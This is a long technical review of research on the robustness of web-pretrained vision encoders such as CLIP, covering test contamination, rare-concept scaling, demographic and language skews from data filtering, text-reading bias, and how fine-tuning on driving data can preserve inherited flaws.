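When Nguyen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million pictures from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, effective robustness fell between the levels produced by 15 million pictures from either source alone. Using all 30 million gave the same intermediate result. The extra data can still raise accuracy, but the model stays on the line set by the mixture of sources. The models and datasets were fairly small, so the result may not fully carry over to today's encoders. But it suggests that adding a billion general web pictures could dilute the benefit of a smaller set suited to driving.

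### The choice of reference test

Comparisons of effective robustness between models with different training data can reverse when the standard test changes. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the standard test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was drawn from YFCC.

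A model tends to score lower on a standard test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a low score on the shifted test too, which the model easily exceeds. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet, so part of its apparent robustness may have come from an ImageNet score that understated its ability.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted the shifted score from two standard tests at once, one for each training set:

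β(x, y) = expit(wₓ logit(x) + w_y logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are the two standard accuracies, logit stretches the scale as before, and expit reverses it. The weights wₓ, w_y and b come from fitting the scores of many models. With this correction, most of the differences shrank. In one comparison on CIFAR-10.2, a test set of small pictures, the average effective robustness of ImageNet models fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Shi and colleagues report that the gains of CLIP-like models also shrank.

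This undermines the claim that CLIP is unusually robust to changes in the type of image, but it doesn't lower CLIP's accuracy on sketches and odd viewpoints. For a carmaker, accuracy measured on pictures from the roads where the car will drive is more useful than evidence of special robustness.

### Removing the closest pictures

Web-scraped training data probably includes some of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images in LAION-400M, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Similarity clearly helped, as a CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near-copy.

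To find out how much of CLIP's performance depended on such matches, they retrained it without them. They started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar ImageNet photograph, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that photograph. This removed 8.3 million images, many more than the exact copies. Afterwards, no test sketch was closer to the new training set than to ImageNet alone.

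Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell surprisingly little, from 50.21% to 44.78%. The retrained model scored 68.34% on ImageNet itself. Ordinary ImageNet models with that accuracy score roughly 14% on the sketches, so the retrained model's effective robustness was about 31 points (44.78 − 14). The objection about mismatched reference tests is weaker here because this model had trained on ImageNet's photographs too.

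CLIP had evidently not just memorised the test. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own experiment, which had left other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, they had removed the most similar dog sketches but not sketches of cats, chairs and lorries.

### Removing every drawing

Members of the same group closed that gap a year later. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "domain contamination" for cases where the training data contains the same kind of image as a test meant to be unfamiliar. For example, a sketch of a cat in the training data contaminates a test on sketches of dogs, even though the two pictures are not duplicates.

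They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as photographs ("natural" images), renditions or ambiguous cases. They distinguished photographs from renditions by texture, since a photograph keeps fine surface detail that a drawing, painting or graphic simplifies or flattens. They then used these labels to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the 200 million images, and set the threshold so that about 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs. This strict threshold discarded many real photographs and left a set of about 57 million, called LAION-Natural.

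Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained the same CLIP design from scratch on LAION-Natural and on equally large sets that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five tests with photographs and seven with renditions. Several of the tests also contained the wrong kind of image, so they repeated the measurement on cleaned versions.

| Training data, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs (cleaned) | Renditions (cleaned) |
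|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 36.88% | 21.98% | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% | 36.99% | 39.58% |
| Photographs with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% | 38.97% | 40.78% |

The last row makes it fairly clear that the loss came from a lack of renditions in the training data. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests and barely changed accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was also much the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

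The photograph-only model still scored 17.81% on tests with hundreds of categories, far above chance. Some of that accuracy reflects real transfer from photographs to drawings, but some may come from renditions the classifier missed, since a 2% error rate across 57 million pictures could mean about a million mistakes.

This result is consistent with the earlier one because the two experiments removed different images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had deleted the closest matches to six tests from the 2023 training data, but when they ran their classifiers on what remained, at least 6.4% of the images, or more than 11 million, were still renditions. A model could learn what drawings look like from those renditions and what dogs look like from photographs, then combine the two to recognize a drawing of a dog. A model trained without any drawings could not learn what they look like.

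Applied to driving, this would mean that a model needs to have seen plenty of fog, but not a particular junction in fog. That is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments removed fog, darkness or snow from the training data. Such conditions might be easier for a model to handle than drawings. On the tests of difficult photographs, including ObjectNet, the photograph-only model had as much effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture. But this is weak evidence, because its training data may well have included photographs from odd angles.

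Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of image, provided someone can train a classifier to separate them. Night-time and snow look like good candidates. A developer could remove every night-time picture from a large dataset, train an encoder on the rest and test it on night driving. It would be harder to decide which pictures to remove for a dirty lens or low winter sun.

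### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Another way to avoid contamination is to invent test conditions that nobody posts online. For years researchers tested robustness with ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, simulated weather and compression faults to ImageNet pictures. These faults were rare in ImageNet's training photographs, but they are common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found matching examples by searching LAION for the names of the faults. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has seen many pictures with the same faults.

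Their replacement uses six artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image and their colours sideways.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes patches from other images over it.
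- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Li and colleagues had 58 vision models sort the pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat, and car or truck. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of the pictures. In a darkened laboratory, 19 people did the same task for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and earned a bonus for good results.

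The best models matched or beat the best people. The best model was far ahead on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. People and models performed about equally well on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest Vertical Lines distortion. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on distorted pictures. If web-trained models only memorised familiar conditions, they should have done badly on these six distortions.

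Familiarity with the distortions still made a large difference. One very large model, pretrained with CLIP's method on two billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 24.6% on pictures with stickers and 45.2% on pictures with mosaics. After further training on pictures with the same distortions, its accuracy rose to 67.4% and 80.6%, respectively. These gains show that the distorted pictures contained enough information for higher accuracy, but the model had not learned to use it.

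The comparison with people also favours the models more than it may seem to. Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model for each distortion separately, but a car can't switch models whenever the view changes. The task was to name the main object in a picture, which is easier than finding a pedestrian in a street and judging the distance, and none of the distortions looks much like spray on a windscreen.

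How the models fail may matter more to safety engineers than how often. Li and colleagues measured whether models and people made mistakes on the same pictures, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same pictures and 0 means no more overlap than chance. The values ranged from 0 to 0.4. Models probably use different cues from people, including the background. So an engineer who picks out the test footage that looks difficult will miss many scenes that are difficult for the model.

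### What a logarithmic law means for rare hazards

The evidence so far concerns conditions that affect a whole picture, such as drawing style or distortion. Roads also contain rare objects, and for these the number of training examples matters a great deal. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five web datasets. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared these counts with how well 34 models handled each concept.

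Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

acc(n) = a + b log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching pictures in the training data, b is the gain from a tenfold increase in n, and a sets the starting level. The pattern held for CLIP models and image generators, and for datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures, and after Udandarao and colleagues took a set of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test images. Near-copies of the test images therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

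They did not measure road hazards, but an invented example shows what the law would mean for one. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 captioned pictures of overturned lorries, a model trained on it recognises 40% of the overturned lorries in a test, and b is 10 percentage points. Then a is 10, because 10 + 10 × 3 = 40. To recognise 90%, the model would need n = 10⁸, or 100 million such pictures, which is a quarter of the size of LAION-400M.

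Enlarging the whole dataset doesn't close the gap between common and rare things. If the same dataset has 10 million pictures of ordinary cars, the formula gives 80% for cars and 40% for overturned lorries. Ten times as much data in the same proportions raises these to 90% and 50%, so the gap is still 40 points. In reality the line has to flatten before it reaches 100%, so the gap would eventually close, but only with an enormous amount of data.

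The same arithmetic is a good reason to collect rare pictures deliberately. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of overturned lorries takes 9,000 new pictures. Adding those 9,000 by enlarging a general dataset of one billion images in the same proportions would take nine billion new images. The formula predicts the same 10-point gain either way.

That prediction is only a rough guide for a carmaker, because the law comes from comparing different concepts, not from adding pictures of one concept and measuring the change. Rare things may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. Udandarao and colleagues tested the least common concepts directly by collecting 130,000 pictures of 290 of them, including eggnog and the worm snake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Rarity may not explain the whole drop, though, since a worm snake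 is difficult to tell from other snakes even for people who have seen a few.

The gap was smaller for larger models. Among the high-capacity models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

Udandarao and colleagues also found that over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare for datasets of their size. Largely the same concepts were common in each dataset, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although the datasets' makers had collected and filtered them in very different ways. A developer who adds a second web dataset will therefore probably get more examples of the concepts that were already common in the first.

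Hazards that are rare on the web may be common on the road. People photograph burning lorries and name them in the caption. They seldom photograph a strip of torn tyre in the middle lane, and if a picture happens to include one, the caption probably doesn't mention it. A web-trained model may therefore be better prepared for spectacular hazards than for dull ones. The law is also based on counts of single concepts, while many dangerous scenes are unusual combinations of ordinary things, such as a mattress on a motorway. However, a car doesn't have to identify an obstacle to brake for it.

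### What can a carmaker check?

A carmaker needs a model that can handle the conditions on its routes, such as rain, darkness, tunnels and roadworks. If all of these are well represented in the training data, that is enough, whether or not a researcher would call the result generalisation. But it is difficult to find out how well the training data covers them.

Nguyen and colleagues note that the developers of CLIP, ALIGN, Flamingo and several other well-known models all used private datasets and often published little about how they collected or filtered them. Udandarao and colleagues list WebLI, which was used to train the earliest model Alpamayo 1.5 builds on, among the closed datasets. A carmaker adapting Alpamayo 1.5 therefore can't count the foggy junctions in WebLI or repeat the LAION-Natural experiment on it.

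Open web datasets can serve as a rough substitute for private ones, because the same concepts tend to be common or rare in both. A hazard that hardly appears in LAION is probably rare in a private web dataset too. Finding many pictures of a hazard in LAION is less reassuring, since a private dataset's filter may have removed them.

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked for signs of robustness inside the model, which an outsider can check without the training data if the weights are available. They compared 16 robust CLIP encoders with less robust models of the same design. In most of the robust encoders, a few numbers in the embedding were far larger than the others. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with the kurtosis:

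K = (1/d) Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in one embedding, μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. The fourth power makes a few extreme values dominate the sum. K is about 3 for normally distributed numbers. Averaged over ImageNet's test pictures, K was about 3 for the non-robust models and much higher for most of the robust ones.

A high value thus suggests that a model is robust, but a low one doesn't rule this out. When Crabbé and colleagues fine-tuned models on ImageNet, the extreme values disappeared, yet most of the models kept part of their robustness. Crabbé and colleagues studied sketches, renditions and the other ImageNet tests, not driving, so a carmaker can't use the value to judge whether the encoder has seen enough wet roads at night.

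## How does the choice of web data decide what and whom a model sees well?

Developers discard most of the image-caption pairs they collect from the web, and they keep some kinds of picture far more often than others. The best-documented effects come from a filter that compares each picture with its caption. In one dataset, it kept English captions more than twice as often as captions in other languages. It also favours pictures that have their caption printed on them, which teaches models to read text when they should recognise objects. How far these effects carry over to a pedestrian detector is less clear, because the detector also learns from street footage, which has its own gaps.

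### From web page to training set

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers built two well-known open collections, LAION and DataComp. DataComp is a benchmark for comparing filters, and its raw collection, CommonPool, holds 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Both collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The archive contains only what people put online, so a product photograph may appear on hundreds of shop pages while a village road doesn't appear.

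Software then keeps only the images that have alt-text. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites, where 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text. Of the rest, 10.9% had useless text such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to rank higher in search engines, so shops probably supply more of it than private individuals do. A frame from the middle of a dashcam video has no alt-text unless somebody extracts and posts it.

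Some developers keep only pictures with English captions, as LAION did for LAION-2B, the English part of its larger LAION-5B collection. This removes every picture captioned in another language, including many that show things English speakers rarely photograph.

The similarity filter comes next. For each image x and caption t, it computes

s(x, t) = f(x) · g(t) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

where f(x) is the image's embedding and g(t) is the caption's. The filter keeps the pair if s is above a threshold, which was 0.28 for LAION-2B. DataComp's version keeps the top 30% of pairs. In both cases OpenAI's CLIP supplies the embeddings, so a picture that CLIP fails to recognise tends to drop out of the training data for later models. The developers chose these thresholds by how well the resulting models did on tests such as ImageNet. OpenAI's documentation put any deployed use of CLIP out of scope, and Hong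 and colleagues argue that filtering data for a deployed model is such a use.

DataComp also applied a safety filter, which discards images and texts that classifiers flag as sexual or otherwise offensive. Such classifiers make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. In earlier research, hate-speech detectors were more likely to flag text written by African Americans. A filter against violent images could also remove crash scenes, which a driving model needs.

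Deduplication removes repeated pairs and so reduces the weight of pictures that many sites copy. Some developers also remove near-copies to speed up training, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) note in *T-MARS*. Removing near-copies carries a risk for driving, because software that compares embeddings could treat two pictures of a junction as duplicates when they differ only in the colour of the traffic light.

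Finally, developers can reweight the data so that common concepts don't crowd out rare ones, though this can only help concepts that someone has thought to count. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that the MetaCLIP dataset was more balanced than the other web datasets they examined because its makers had reweighted it in this way.

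### Whose pictures pass the similarity filter?

Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's similarity filter on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, of which 3.84 million passed. The data contained no information about the people in the pictures, so they estimated it by searching captions for words such as "lesbian" or "Muslim", running language-detection software, and using Amazon's Rekognition service to guess the age and gender of faces. Then they compared the groups' pass rates, the share of pairs that the filter keeps.

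Language made a large difference. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were English, and 48% of those passed, compared with 30% of all pairs. The English share of the filtered data follows from these figures:

share after = share before × (group's pass rate / overall pass rate) = 35.5% × (0.48 / 0.30) ≈ 57%

The same figures imply a pass rate of about 20% for all other languages combined. This is unsurprising because CLIP had learned from English captions. Spanish, Dutch and French had higher pass rates than most other languages, and languages that were already rare in the raw data tended to have lower ones. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification".

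Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates. The gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and sometimes absent among English captions, so language probably explains much of it.

The gender analysis used about 11,000 pictures in which Rekognition found exactly one face. There were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Among people under 20, pictures of girls and young women were more common and passed the filter more often, but the reverse was true above that age. Captions with the words "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate, so searching captions gives a different impression from counting faces. Captions that mentioned gay, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those with other identity words.

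To compare results by race, Hong and colleagues grouped faces by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of reference photographs whose subjects had stated their race. Pictures in the Asian group passed the filter least often, followed by the white and Latino groups, and those in the Black group passed most often. The white group still made up a majority of the filtered data, having started at 66.8% of the raw data. These groups show which faces have similar CLIP embeddings, which may not match how the people would describe themselves.

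The filtered dataset has a different make-up from the raw one, but this doesn't prove that the filter rejects pictures because of who is in them. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt-text.

The logarithmic law that Udandarao and colleagues found gives a rough estimate of how much such differences would change what a model recognises. In the invented example of the overturned lorries, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in pictures. At that rate, because men's pictures passed the filter about 1.15 times as often as women's, the difference in accuracy would be 10 × log₁₀(1.15), or 0.6 points. English captions passed 2.4 times as often as others, which would make a difference of about 4 points. By this estimate, the filter's gender skew matters little for recognising people, and its language skew matters moderately.

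But the estimate only counts pictures, and the filter also changes which kinds of pictures of each group remain. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Their pictures tend to be sharp, well lit and carefully labelled. This bias towards posed photographs may be a bigger problem than the gender skew for a car that has to detect pedestrians in the rain.

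### English captions and poor households

*No Filter* reports an experiment on how filtering the data changes the finished model, which an audit of the data can't show. The researchers trained SigLIP-type encoders on three versions of WebLI, the Google collection also used for SigLIP 2. One version had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same worldwide pictures as the second, with every caption translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs and repeated every run three times. The table compares the English-only models with those trained on translated worldwide data.

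| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Everyday objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture (COCO) | 59.3% | 54.0% |

All five differences are statistically significant. A developer who judged the models by ImageNet and COCO, as most do, would choose English-only data and never notice its drawbacks. For example, English-only models sometimes mistake foreign landmarks for Western ones. One labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

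Dollar Street contains photographs of ordinary objects in homes in 63 countries, along with each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects in homes with up to $200 a month and 62.4% in homes with $1,998 or more, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. Dropping the language filter and training on worldwide data reduced the gap by about a sixth, to 27.4 points. The rest must have other causes, such as the small number of pictures from poor households on the web, or category names that fit their belongings badly. These are fairly small models from 2024, so the gap may be different in current ones.

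English-only training left the image embeddings with less usable information about how places differ, as well as making the model worse at matching pictures with words. The researchers froze each image encoder and trained a simple classifier on its embeddings to identify the country each picture came from. With 25 examples per country from GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder and 36.5% with the worldwide one. A carmaker that freezes such an encoder and sells cars in Jakarta or Lagos should probably worry about how well it recognizes handcarts, three-wheeled taxis and local road signs, though none of these tests covered roads.

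Curation can also narrow the gap. When the researchers trained the model on five parts English data to one part worldwide data, landmark accuracy rose from 43.8% to 46.4%, while ImageNet accuracy stayed almost the same, at 70.3%. SigLIP 2's mostly English mixture is a similar compromise, although the proportions aren't directly comparable.

A similarity filter also doesn't have to favour the West so strongly. In another experiment, the researchers used a scoring model trained on worldwide data to filter out about 60% of the data. Models trained on the filtered worldwide data still did better on Dollar Street, landmarks and GeoDE than those trained on filtered English data.

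### How a filter taught models to read

The clearest example of a filtering rule shaping a model's behaviour concerns printed words. Lin, He and colleagues (2023) traced this effect from the filtering score to the dataset and then to the trained model in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*.

Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to score how closely LAION pictures containing printed text matched their captions. The average similarity was 0.336. It fell to 0.297 when they used software to paint over the text, but only to 0.326 when they painted over randomly chosen areas. Removing the text therefore took away more than two-thirds of the average score's margin above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. Evidently, the filter would let through many pictures mainly because their captions repeated the words printed on them.

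Text-reading software found printed words in 54.6% of LAION-2B's nearly two billion images. In a third of all the images, the caption repeated at least one of those words. Lin and colleagues call these "parrot captions". Typical examples are the captions of book covers, posters, advertisements and slides. The dataset would contain some of these even without the CLIP-score filter, because book covers are common on the web. In CC12M, whose makers filtered with rules instead of CLIP scores, 6.2% of caption words were also printed in the image, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

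Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on sets of 3 million image-caption pairs to test how these captions affect a model. They sorted the pairs by how much the similarity score fell when they painted over the text in the image.

| Fall in score without the text | Average score of the original pairs | ImageNet accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
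| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The pairs that the filter scored highest produced the worst model. A random sample of the same size gave 20.4%.

Text in a picture does little harm if the caption doesn't repeat it. A model trained only on pictures whose text shared no words with their captions reached 19.3% accuracy, close to that of a model trained on the random sample. When the pictures contained every word of their captions, accuracy fell to 1.2%. A model can match such a picture with its caption by reading the text, so the contrastive loss does little to teach it what a wine bottle or a bicycle looks like.

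Models trained on parrot captions, which repeat text visible in the picture, matched captions to pictures well when the pictures contained printed words but badly when they didn't. This fits the earlier test in which CLIP was shown the name of one colour printed in another and usually gave the written word. OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-2B, was even better than OpenAI's CLIP at matching words with pictures of those words on a blank background. If developers use models like OpenCLIP to filter the next dataset, the bias towards text could grow with each generation.

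A model might embed a van carrying a large text-only advert for bicycles closer to "bicycle" than it should, and an attacker could exploit the same tendency with a written sign. But a driving model has to read signs such as "road closed", so removing all text from its training data would be the wrong remedy. Lin and colleagues also pretrained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures, on different sets of captions. Compared with a random sample, a set dominated by printed text raised BLIP's accuracy on questions that require reading from 15.4% to 21.1%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 71.1% to 66.0%.

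Maini and colleagues sorted 500 image-caption pairs from LAION by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the text printed in the image matched the caption, while in another 19.1% both the text and the visible object matched. They then added artificial examples of each kind to a small training set. Images that matched only through their text lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled ones. Images that showed the right object helped about equally with or without text.

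T-MARS covers the text in each picture with the surrounding colour, recalculates the similarity score and drops the pairs that now score badly. The model still trains on the original pictures, including their text. On a DataComp pool of 128 million pairs, training without a filter gave 17.6% accuracy on ImageNet, the ordinary CLIP filter gave 27.3%, and T-MARS gave 33.0%. So even the flawed CLIP filter is much better than none, at least for ImageNet.

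T-MARS also throws away useful pictures. From the 500 hand-sorted pairs, it removed 95 of the 103 whose pictures matched their captions only through text, but also 76 of the 234 whose pictures had no text and did match. Maini and colleagues' claim that the method contains no group bias is doubtful, because it still ranks pictures by CLIP similarity, and filtering by CLIP similarity kept some groups' pictures more often than others' in Hong and colleagues' audit.

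### Rare objects and carefully chosen data

Web data contains far more pictures of some things than of others, and a model could learn to favour the common ones. CLIP does this less than an ordinary classifier. Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on each ImageNet class correlated less strongly with the number of training pictures for that class.

Wen and colleagues traced part of CLIP's advantage to its training batches. An ordinary classifier has to choose between all 1,000 classes at every training step, so the common classes always compete with the rare ones. CLIP only has to tell apart the captions in its current batch. A batch of 1,024 captions from their smaller dataset covers only about 600 classes, so many of the common classes are absent when a rare one appears. When they made an ordinary classifier choose from a small random set of classes at each step, its bias towards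 common classes fell to roughly that of a CLIP model trained on simple captions.

That protection has limits. Wen and colleagues trained CLIP on two equally large sets of web pictures, one with natural, very uneven class sizes and one with more even sizes. The uneven set produced a more biased model, but greater variety among the pictures within each class reduced the bias. A developer who wants a model to recognise wheelchair users should therefore look for pictures of many people, chairs and streets, since a thousand studio shots of one person would probably add much less.

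It is less clear how much careful selection improves robustness in general. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on ImageNet pictures that they had altered with noise, geometric patterns or pasted objects, and on existing tests of distortions and artistic renditions. They measured the failure rate F, the percentage of pictures a model had classified correctly but got wrong after the change. Across all the models, it followed this line:

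F = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of training images. The largest of Meta's DINOv2 models had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, and two large SigLIP models came close behind. The SigLIP models were trained on about 155 times as many images as the DINOv2 models, so by this formula their failure rate should have been about 7 percentage points lower. Most CLIP models did worse than the size of their training data would predict.

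Zimmerli and colleagues attribute this to the careful curation of DINOv2's data. They may be right, but they compared finished models that also differed in size and training method. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a fall of 13.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data. The CLIP models also classified images using typed category names, while some of the others used classifiers trained on ImageNet. The experiments with T-MARS and worldwide captions are better evidence for curation because they changed the data and kept the model the same.

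### Does any of this reach a pedestrian detector?

A pedestrian detector's miss rate is the share of people in view that it fails to find. Wu and colleagues link datasets with too little variety in age, sex and skin tone to higher miss rates for the underrepresented groups, and those higher rates to more accidents among them. This is plausible, but their overview gives no miss rates to support it. It also doesn't distinguish web data from street footage. A detector trained entirely on hand-labelled driving video would have the same problem if the video showed few children.

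An earlier study, cited by Hong and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of a fault in CLIP itself. In that study, CLIP misclassified pictures of Black people as non-human more often than pictures of other groups. CLIP wasn't trained on driving footage, so driving footage can't be the cause. But classifying a picture of a person is a different task from finding a distant figure in a street, and a carmaker would normally train the encoder further or add new layers. The result is a good reason to test a detector for the same fault, but it can't be used to estimate the detector's miss rate.

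Comparing detectors that are already on the market can show whether a gap exists, but usually not where it came from. To separate the effect of web pretraining, a developer would have to train two detectors on the same street footage and change only the web data behind the encoder. The effect on the gap between groups A and B is then

effect = (mA − mB) with web data 1 − (mA − mB) with web data 2

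where mA and mB are the two groups' miss rates. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the first detector misses 12% of children and 7% of adults, and the second misses 11% and 8%. The gaps are 5 and 3 points, so the choice of web data accounts for 2 points. The remaining 3 points could come from the street footage, from whatever the two web datasets have in common, or from the task itself. Children are smaller and fill fewer pixels, so the test should compare them with adults who appear at the same size and in similar light.

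The first obstacle to measuring how well a detector sees wheelchair users is that test sets may include too few of them. If a detector misses about 10% of people, a test with 100 wheelchair users has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so a 5-point difference in miss rate between them and other people could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 wheelchair users, the margin would still be nearly 2 points.

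The source of a fault also matters in robots and medical models. If a model that reads X-rays misses more disease in one group of patients, it may have inherited the fault from web pretraining or learned it from a hospital archive in which that group had fewer scans or less accurate diagnoses. More varied web data would help with the first cause but do little about the second.

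## Does fine-tuning on driving data remove inherited flaws?

Fine-tuning can remove an inherited flaw if the driving data contain enough examples that contradict it and developers let every layer of the model change. A flaw tends to survive if it concerns something missing from the driving data. This matters because the strongest reply to Gal's worry is that nobody puts a model trained only on web data in a car. Waymo and NVIDIA train theirs further on driving data, and Gal acknowledged that tuning might recover lost information. But this training can destroy useful knowledge the model gained from the web, and methods that preserve that knowledge can preserve the flaws too.

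### A flaw that the driving data never touch

A linear model, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature of a scene by a weight and adds up the results. Take an invented one that decides whether to brake. The feature x₁ is 1 when something blocks the lane, and x₂ is 1 when there is fog. The probability of braking is:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose pretraining left the weights at (1, −2). The −2 is a flaw, because it makes the model less likely to brake in fog. After each driving example, fine-tuning changes the weights by:

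Δw = −η (p − y) x

Here y is 1 if the human driver braked and 0 if not, and η sets the step size. The change in the weights is always a multiple of the input x. If all the footage comes from a sunny city, x₂ is 0 in every example, so the second weight never changes.

Suppose the drivers braked for 95% of obstacles. Training converges when the model also gives a 95% probability of braking for an obstacle, which happens at w₁ = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, so the final weights are (2.94, −2). On the first foggy day, an obstacle scores 2.94 − 2 = 0.94, and the probability of braking drops from 95% to 72%. No test on footage from the sunny city could reveal this drop, because the second weight has no effect there.

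Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove the general version for this kind of model:

ŵ = w* + P⊥w₀

The final weights ŵ have two parts. The first, w*, is determined by the fine-tuning data alone. The second, P⊥w₀, is the part of the starting weights w₀ that lies outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs (everything you can build by scaling and adding those inputs). In the example, w* is (2.94, 0) and P⊥w₀ is (0, −2).

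Adding foggy footage may not be enough to meet the "span" condition. Suppose a third feature records whether the headlights are on, with a starting weight of 0, and every foggy example was filmed with them on. If drivers brake as often in fog as in clear weather, fine-tuning only has to make the fog and headlight weights add up to zero. It moves both by the same amount, so the fog weight ends at −1 and the headlight weight at +1. In fog with the headlights off, the model brakes for 87% of obstacles instead of 95%.

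Real encoders are nonlinear, and their layers use many of the same weights for clear and foggy scenes, so training on clear roads also changes how the model responds to fog, in ways the developers didn't choose. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights towards zero unless the training data counteract it. The linear model therefore shows how a flaw can survive fine-tuning, but can't be used to predict which flaws will survive in a real encoder.

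### What pretraining does for a biased driving dataset

If pretraining had set the fog weight correctly, fine-tuning would preserve that too, and a car with no fog in its fine-tuning data could still brake in fog. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data. It does little to correct biases in those data, which determine how the model treats familiar inputs.

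They checked this on real networks by tinting ImageNet pictures. In one test, the tint correlated with the picture's category during fine-tuning but not in the test pictures, and pretrained models had almost no effective robustness. In another, only the test pictures were tinted, and pretrained models did much better. Pretraining also helped when the test pictures were upside down, but not when the test only changed how common each category was.

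Results were similar on ImageNetV2, whose pictures closely resemble ImageNet's. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with models trained from scratch. The best pretrained model had an effective robustness of only 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. Fang and colleagues reported that CLIP lost less accuracy on ImageNetV2, but they tested it without fine-tuning.

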